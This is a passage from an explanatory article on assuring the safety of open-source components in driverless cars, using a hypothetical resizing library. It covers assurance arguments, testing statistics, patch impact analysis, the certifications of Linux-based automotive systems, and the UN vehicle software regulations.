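| Containment: if the library does worse than that, the vehicle notices and slows down | Tests of the wrapper and of the memory partition | The wrapper checks only 100 pixels per frame |

The second and third subclaims both depend on the limit of one brightness step. If the detector team had tested only swapped colours and shifted images, both teams could have thorough results, but the argument would still be incomplete because the detector's response to brightness changes would be untested.

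Containment provides some protection if the behaviour subclaim is false, but there is less protection if the origin subclaim is false. If the vehicle contains a different build from the one assessed, the test results and static analysis describe the wrong file, and only the run-time checks still apply.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the term *innocuity* for the requirement that unused functions do no harm, and software libraries are their example.

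### How an assessor would attack it

Bloomfield and colleagues call a reason to doubt a claim a *defeater*. A *rebutting* defeater is a reason to believe the claim is false. For example, if the assessor finds one frame that libresize resizes wrongly, the behaviour subclaim fails as written, and the maker has to repair the library or narrow the claim to exclude such frames.

An *undercutting* defeater weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. An assessor could find several here. Both rebuilds may have used a compiler from the same download. The engineer who wrote the reference calculation may have read libresize's code first and copied its mistake about pixel centres. Simulated images may be cleaner than real ones, so the detector may tolerate errors in them that it would not tolerate on the road. The wrapper discards bad frames, but perhaps nobody tested what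 the planner does after ten discarded frames in a row.

The most damaging attack is probably on the side claim that the four subclaims cover everything. None of them covers the program that calls libresize, which could pass the wrong image width, or ignore an error message and send the previous frame to the detector. The maker would need a fifth subclaim that the program uses the library correctly, with its own tests.

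Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest writing a counter-case, an argument that the claim is false. Someone who sets out to show that libresize is dangerous will look for different evidence than someone who hopes it is safe.

An assessor could summarise the result as a number. If the top claim needed all four subclaims, and the assessor had 95% confidence in each, multiplying would give 0.95⁴, or 81%, assuming the doubts are independent. Without that assumption, the four doubts of 5% add up to at most 20%, so confidence is at least 80%. But the 95% figures are judgements, and Bloomfield and colleagues describe methods for calculating such confidence as a research topic. In many cases, assessors instead work through the defeaters until none seems significant.

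### Whether driving tests could replace the argument

A developer with a large test fleet might object that all this is unnecessary because driving tests exercise the library, the detector and the brakes together under real conditions. If the vehicle drives safely for long enough, the developer might argue, it doesn't matter who wrote the resizing code. The objection has some merit, because driving tests can reveal interactions that component tests miss, and a safe trip is closer to what the public wants than documentation is.

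Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody can drive for long enough to establish very low failure rates. If a system runs for *n* hours without failing and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will run for another *n* without failing is only about 50%. Supporting a claim of one failure per billion hours, the standard for catastrophic failures in airliners, would take about 115,000 years of testing, or over a century with 1,000 copies running at once.

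US drivers have a little over ten fatal accidents per billion miles, so a target of one death per billion miles for driverless cars would be about ten times better. At an average of 30 miles per hour, that is one death in 33 million hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 100 million hours without a death, which the fleet of 10,000 vehicles considered earlier would accumulate in a little over three years. But Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that the public would accept a tenfold improvement. Germany has about 3,200 traffic deaths a year, and they quote Herbert Diess, a former head of Volkswagen, who thought that even 320 a year from driverless cars would be a disaster. If the target is 100 times better than human drivers, the fleet would need 33 years of driving, all with software whose behaviour hasn't changed.

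Evidence about components helps because it changes what a clean test record means. Suppose the engineers are 95% confident, before testing, that the system has no dangerous faults. The remaining doubt *d* is 5%. If the system does have a fault, let *y* be the probability that it nevertheless passes a test of *n* hours. The probability of a failure in the next *n* hours, given a clean test, is then

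*d* × *y* × (1 − *y*) / (1 − *d* + *d* × *y*)

The engineers don't know *y*, but they can find its worst case. A system with a very high failure rate would probably have failed the test, and one with a very low rate will probably survive the next period too. The worst value of *y* is close to one half, which gives a failure probability of about 1.3%, compared with 50% for the unexamined system. With a prior confidence of only 50%, the worst case would be about 17%.

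Bloomfield and Rushby use a more general form of this reasoning, *conservative Bayesian inference*, to argue that after *n* hours without failure, such a system is likely to run for another 10*n*. A maker could support the first 100,000 hours on the road with 10,000 hours of testing, then use each year's experience to justify the next year of operation. They note that Koopman criticises this approach when it rests on accumulated driving alone, but accepts it when there is justified confidence beforehand.

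This is a strong reply, though it depends heavily on the 95%. If the engineers are overconfident about their components, the calculation will be too optimistic. The approach also assumes that the future will resemble the past, and Bloomfield and Rushby say that software updates, among other things, can break this assumption.

### What an update invalidates

An update to libresize changes the file's hash, so the SBOM entry and the rebuilds no longer match what is in the vehicle. The other subclaims may still hold. An update to a different component can also invalidate part of the argument for libresize.

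| Change | Origin | Behaviour | Effect on the model | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security patch, same pixels | Repeat | Repeat the tests | Evidence carries over | Repeat the wrapper tests |
| Faster blending routine, different pixels | Repeat | Repeat the tests and the analysis | Repeat | Review the wrapper's limits |
| New compiler, same source | Repeat | Repeat the tests | Repeat if the pixels differ | Repeat the wrapper tests |
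| Retrained detector | Still valid | Still valid | Repeat | Look for new failures shared with the lidar |
| New camera firmware | Still valid | Check the frame format | Repeat | Repeat the timing checks |

The retrained detector is the easiest case to overlook because the library team has changed nothing and receives no notice. But the tolerance of one brightness step came from tests of the old detector.

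### Impact analysis for a patched library

*Impact analysis* means working out what a change could affect before approving it. Suppose the volunteers release libresize 2.4.2 because a damaged image header can make version 2.4.1 write past the end of its memory.

The maker first needs to know whether the flaw affects its vehicles. In *Approaches on Assessing Safe Usage of Linux*, Stewart of the Linux Foundation describes a search that starts with the list of software installed in the product and works back to the build and, if necessary, the source files. If the vehicle's build leaves out the faulty code, or its configuration makes the code unreachable, the maker records the reason and does nothing more. The analysis would end here for a flaw in libresize's text-drawing functions, because the maker removed them. This flaw is in the code that reads frames, so the analysis continues.

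**Changed code.** The engineer compares the two versions and finds that the new release contains a six-line security fix and a faster blending routine. The maker can take the whole release or *backport* the fix, which means applying only those six lines to version 2.4.1. Backporting leaves less to check, but it creates a version that nobody else uses, so bug reports from other users become less relevant and every later fix must be backported too.

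To check whether the update changed the numerical output, the engineer runs the old and new versions on a million recorded frames and compares every pixel. If the maker backported the six lines, all the pixels should match. Matching pixels and a review showing that the patch doesn't touch the arithmetic together support a substitution step: the new version is equivalent to the old one for valid frames, so the evidence about the detector still applies. Matching pixels would not be enough without the review, because the recordings might not include the conditions in which the versions differ.

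If the maker takes the whole release, some pixels will probably change. The engineer then checks the largest difference, where it occurs, and whether the new output is still within one step of the reference. Two versions can each be within one step of the correct value and still differ from each other by two steps.

If any pixels differ, the detector team repeats its tests with the new library and compares individual detections, including borderline cases such as distant pedestrians. The team then repeats the fault-injection runs that set the tolerance.

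**Renewed approval.** The maker adds a test with the damaged header, updates the SBOM and the assurance case, and gives the assessor the comparison instead of the full evidence file. After approval, the maker can send the update to a few vehicles first and watch for changes in braking. Tesla's 2021 recall shows why this is worthwhile, as reports of false braking came in soon after customers received the faulty firmware.

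For a single library, an engineer might do all this in a few days, most of it with automated tests. A vehicle with hundreds of packages needs a way to find out which tests and claims each change affects.

### Linking evidence to versions

SPDX, one of the two common SBOM formats, is gaining a *safety profile* for this purpose. The ELISA Project's *The SPDX Safety Profile Release Candidate* (2025) treats every safety document as part of the bill of materials, like every screw and microcontroller. Requirements, source files, tests and test results each get an entry, linked by named relationships such as "hasRequirement", "hasTest" and "hasEvidence".

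In Stewart's example, a source file has one requirement with three tests, and each test has produced a log. When someone fixes a bug in the file, a program can follow the links and list the three outdated logs. Impact analysis may also produce a new requirement, which needs its own test and log. For libresize, the links could lead from the changed file to the one-step limit, the pixel comparison and the detector tests that rely on it.

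According to Ahmann, a team has been working on the profile since August 2022, and its aims include reproducible impact analyses and a complete model of the dependencies in a safety project. In January, SPDX (2026) published the first release candidate of version 3.1, which includes safety, and warned that features might still change before the stable release. A maker that adopts version 3.1 early may have to convert its records later.

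The assurance case can be part of the same network. Karsai's *Developing and Maintaining the Assurance of Software with Open-Source Components* presents tools from Vanderbilt University that connect requirements, design models, code and test results to the claims they support. After a change, the tools follow these connections to find the affected claims. They can also trace a claim back to everything it depends on. Karsai's example is an underwater robot that inspects pipelines. The claim that it will return safely depends partly on a correct estimate of its remaining battery charge, so the tools would flag that claim for review if the battery software changed.

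Such tools can identify a claim that needs attention, but an engineer still has to decide whether it is true. They also depend on people recording the right links. If nobody connected the detector's training to the library's rounding limit, retraining the detector would raise no flag. A link to a test also doesn't show whether the test is any good.

### Linux as a moving component

These methods are harder to apply to the Linux kernel than to almost any other component. Stewart reports that during the 63 days of work on version 6.13, from November 2024 to January 2025, about 2,000 people from 210 organisations made roughly 13,000 changes, or 8.6 an hour. On an average day they added 6,850 lines of code, modified 1,917 and removed 3,786.

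Most of these changes wouldn't affect a particular vehicle, because much of the kernel is drivers for hardware that the vehicle doesn't have. Makers can also stay on an older version that receives mainly fixes. But even if only 1% of the changes mattered, an engineer would have about 130 to analyse every nine weeks.

The pace is one reason Linux's enormous user base doesn't make it "proven in use", which requires a record for the same item in comparable use. Reaching the 1.2 billion hours for ASIL D within 63 days would take almost 800,000 vehicles running day and night with the same kernel, settings, drivers and hardware. Ahmann suggests using the variety of Linux installations as an argument for diversity instead. That could support a claim that many kinds of users have exercised the code, but not a failure rate for one configuration.

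Linux also lacks a conventional specification. Shape of Code's *A safety-critical certification of the Linux kernel* (2025) points out that the source code specifies what a program does, not what it is supposed to do. Two companies have nevertheless worked with the certification company exida to bring Linux into safety-related systems.

### What exida assessed for Codethink

In May 2025, the British company Codethink announced that exida's assessment "validates Codethink's safety argument" for using its Linux-based system, CTRL OS, at up to SIL 3 or ASIL D (Codethink, 2025). The assessment is narrower than the announcement may suggest.

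In *Results of the IEC 61508 Baseline Safety Case Functional Safety Assessment* (Moore, 2025), exida concludes that Codethink's development process meets the relevant requirements at SIL 3. The assessors worked mainly from a snapshot of the documentation dated 12 February 2025. They found the plans for testing suitable, but "specific test results and scores have not been assessed". According to Moore, Codethink has to complete the process and submit a final safety case before CTRL OS is ready for use at SIL 3 or ASIL D.

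The scope includes four CTRL OS safety features: scheduling critical programs in real time, detecting when one uses more than its share of processor time, detecting when one misses a deadline, and stopping a program. In the example vehicle, these features could help the computer respond to a frozen detector, but they don't deliver the right camera frame or keep libresize out of the planner's memory.

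The announcement led to a dispute about what such an assessment can mean. In *Baseline Safety Assessment for a Linux-based OS to SIL 3 /ASIL D*, Ladkin (2025) objected that IEC 61508 assigns SILs to safety functions, such as keeping the pressure in a chemical reactor within limits. A general-purpose operating system isn't attached to any reactor or vehicle, so Ladkin asked what exactly was suitable to SIL 3.

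Sherwood, of Codethink, replied that as he understood exida's position, CTRL OS is "a safety mechanism with very high diagnostic coverage", meaning that it detects a very high proportion of dangerous failures. He also noted that people working with ISO 26262 routinely certify software on its own to ASIL B. They do, but they assume safety requirements that the vehicle maker must later check. Ladkin's objection is therefore a useful test for any certificate. A maker learns very little from the integrity level if it can't name the function that the operating system performs and the conditions attached to it.

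### What Red Hat's certificate covers

Red Hat's In-Vehicle Operating System went further. In May 2025, Red Hat announced that exida had certified the system's first release to ASIL B as a safety element out of context. A January certificate covered running safety-critical and other programs on the same system. Red Hat's Francis Chow told FOSS Force that that certificate did not yet cover all the operating system's functions. Red Hat (2025) describes the mixed-use certification as meeting "selected requirements" of parts 3 and 6 of ISO 26262.

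The table follows Red Hat's own description of the product.

| Item | In the safety scope | Outside it, or up to the maker |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | Memory management, scheduling, file systems, networking, timers and drivers supplied with the kernel | Drivers from elsewhere |
| Other software | The start-up manager, container software and part of the standard C library | The rest of Red Hat's packages |
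| Hardware | Renesas R-Car S4 | Other computers, until Red Hat adds them |
| Form of delivery | Red Hat's signed binary files | Anything the maker compiles from the source |
| Safety programs | Built on the system with the qualified compiler, using approved functions | Programs built another way |

In the fourth row, the code is open source, so the maker can read and correct it, but Red Hat's certificate does not cover a corrected version that the maker compiles itself.

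The example vehicle would have trouble with the first row. Red Hat requires partners to certify outside kernel drivers to ASIL B or higher, which is hard to do for a compiled camera driver whose supplier has closed. Even an ASIL B certificate isn't enough by itself if pedestrian braking requires ASIL D. Decomposing the requirement across two ASIL B computers wouldn't help if both ran the same Linux, because they would share its systematic faults.

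The kernel contains code that isn't certified to ASIL B, so Red Hat has to argue that this code can't interfere with the certified code. It removes unneeded code and tests the remaining boundary by *fuzzing*, which sends large numbers of unusual inputs through every kernel function available to non-safety programs. It also measures delays in safety-critical programs while non-safety programs are under heavy load, and injects faults to check the kernel's built-in protections. A separate watchdog is the last safeguard. This is substantial evidence about interference, but fuzzing can't prove that no harmful input remains.

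Shape of Code reports that Red Hat used the Linux manual pages as a specification, extracting requirements from them and writing tests. Red Hat seemed not to have linked every requirement to the code and tests yet. The blog roughly estimates that a complete test suite would need 24,000 test files, with one test of correct use and one of incorrect use for each of about 2,000 functions and 10,000 optional behaviours. That excludes tests of combinations. A kernel with most options removed would need fewer.

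### Certifying continuously

A certificate of this kind normally applies to one software configuration on specified hardware. In *Functional safety and continuous certification on Linux*, Red Hat estimates that certifying a whole automotive operating system can take three to five years, and even a small change can take most of a year. Red Hat sells an alternative, so it has an interest in describing the old method as slow. It aims for *continuous certification*, in which the checks become part of the normal update process and keep pace with it.

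Codethink's assessment shows how this might work. exida examined the procedure for making changes, so versions modified under that procedure don't need a new assessment. Every change has to pass a review and automatic tests, and any expectations that depend on what changed are invalid until someone reviews them. exida periodically audits Codethink to check that it is following the procedure.

Continuous certification is probably the only practical way to certify software that changes every week. It also moves much of the judgement from the certification company to the developer. If a Codethink reviewer wrongly decides that a scheduler change is harmless, the update could reach vehicles before the next audit. A vehicle maker that relies on continuous certification should therefore ask for each release's test results and impact analysis as well as the certificate.

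### Security fixes and safety approval

The conflict between speed and care has sharpened in 2026 because AI systems are finding and exploiting flaws in widely used software. In April, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability, so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) found that the ability to exploit flaws had made a real jump, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. Better exploitation alone gives makers less time, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was.

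Patching quickly is risky. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up* (November 2026) that organisations were racing to patch flaws found by AI, and that this rush can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence blamed such patching for an outage at the National Security Agency. The Ultralytics attack also showed that a release described as a fix can be malicious.

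Whether the maker should patch immediately or test first depends on whether waiting adds more risk than testing removes. Suppose a rushed patch has a 2% chance of introducing a dangerous fault, and six weeks of testing would reduce this to 0.2%, a drop of 1.8 percentage points. If attackers have a 1% chance each week of exploiting the flaw, waiting adds about 6 percentage points, and the maker should patch immediately. If an attack requires physical access to the car and the weekly chance is 0.01%, waiting adds only 0.06 points, and the maker should finish the tests. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones accurately. The calculation also treats an attack and a faulty patch as equally harmful, although an attacker may be able to choose the worst moment.

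Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Peter Bishop that gives some support to patching. Under plausible assumptions, finding and repairing faults makes a fleet considerably safer in the long run, even if some repairs are imperfect and the vehicles keep operating in the meantime. The model covers faults that are found in operation, so it doesn't show how long to test a fix for a flaw that attackers are looking for.

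The maker can often avoid the choice by reducing the danger while it tests. It might switch off the radio connection through which an attack would arrive, or suspend automated driving. It can also design for fast patches by putting the software that communicates with the internet on a separate computer. If evidence shows that this computer can't interfere with braking, the maker can patch it the same day without reopening the argument for libresize. Keeping the previous version available lets the maker return to it quickly if a patch goes wrong, but returning to it also brings back the security flaw.

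### UN Regulations 155 and 156

Two UN regulations require makers to manage both sides of this conflict. The European Union has applied them to all new cars since July 2024. Japan and other countries also use them, but the United States does not.

UN Regulation No. 155 requires a manufacturer to have a certified cybersecurity management system before it can get approval for a new vehicle type. Authorities must renew the certificate at least every three years. The system must cover development, production and the years afterwards, including risks from suppliers. The manufacturer must also monitor its vehicles for attacks and new vulnerabilities, report to the approval authority at least once a year, and deal "within a reasonable timeframe", which the regulation doesn't define in days, with threats that need a response.

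UN Regulation No. 156 covers software updates and requires a second certified management system. The manufacturer must be able to identify the software versions in its approved systems and the vehicles an update is for, and confirm that the update is compatible with their configuration. Before releasing an update, it must assess whether the update affects other systems or anything the authorities approved. The vehicle must verify that an update is authentic. If an over-the-air update fails, the vehicle must return to the previous version or enter a safe state.

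If an update affects an approved system, the maker may need to extend the approval or apply for a new one. This could apply to a patch for libresize, because UN Regulation No. 152 sets performance requirements for automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians. If the patched library produces identical pixels, the maker has a good argument that braking performance is unchanged. Otherwise, the repeated detector and braking tests provide the evidence for deciding whether the approval needs to be extended or replaced.
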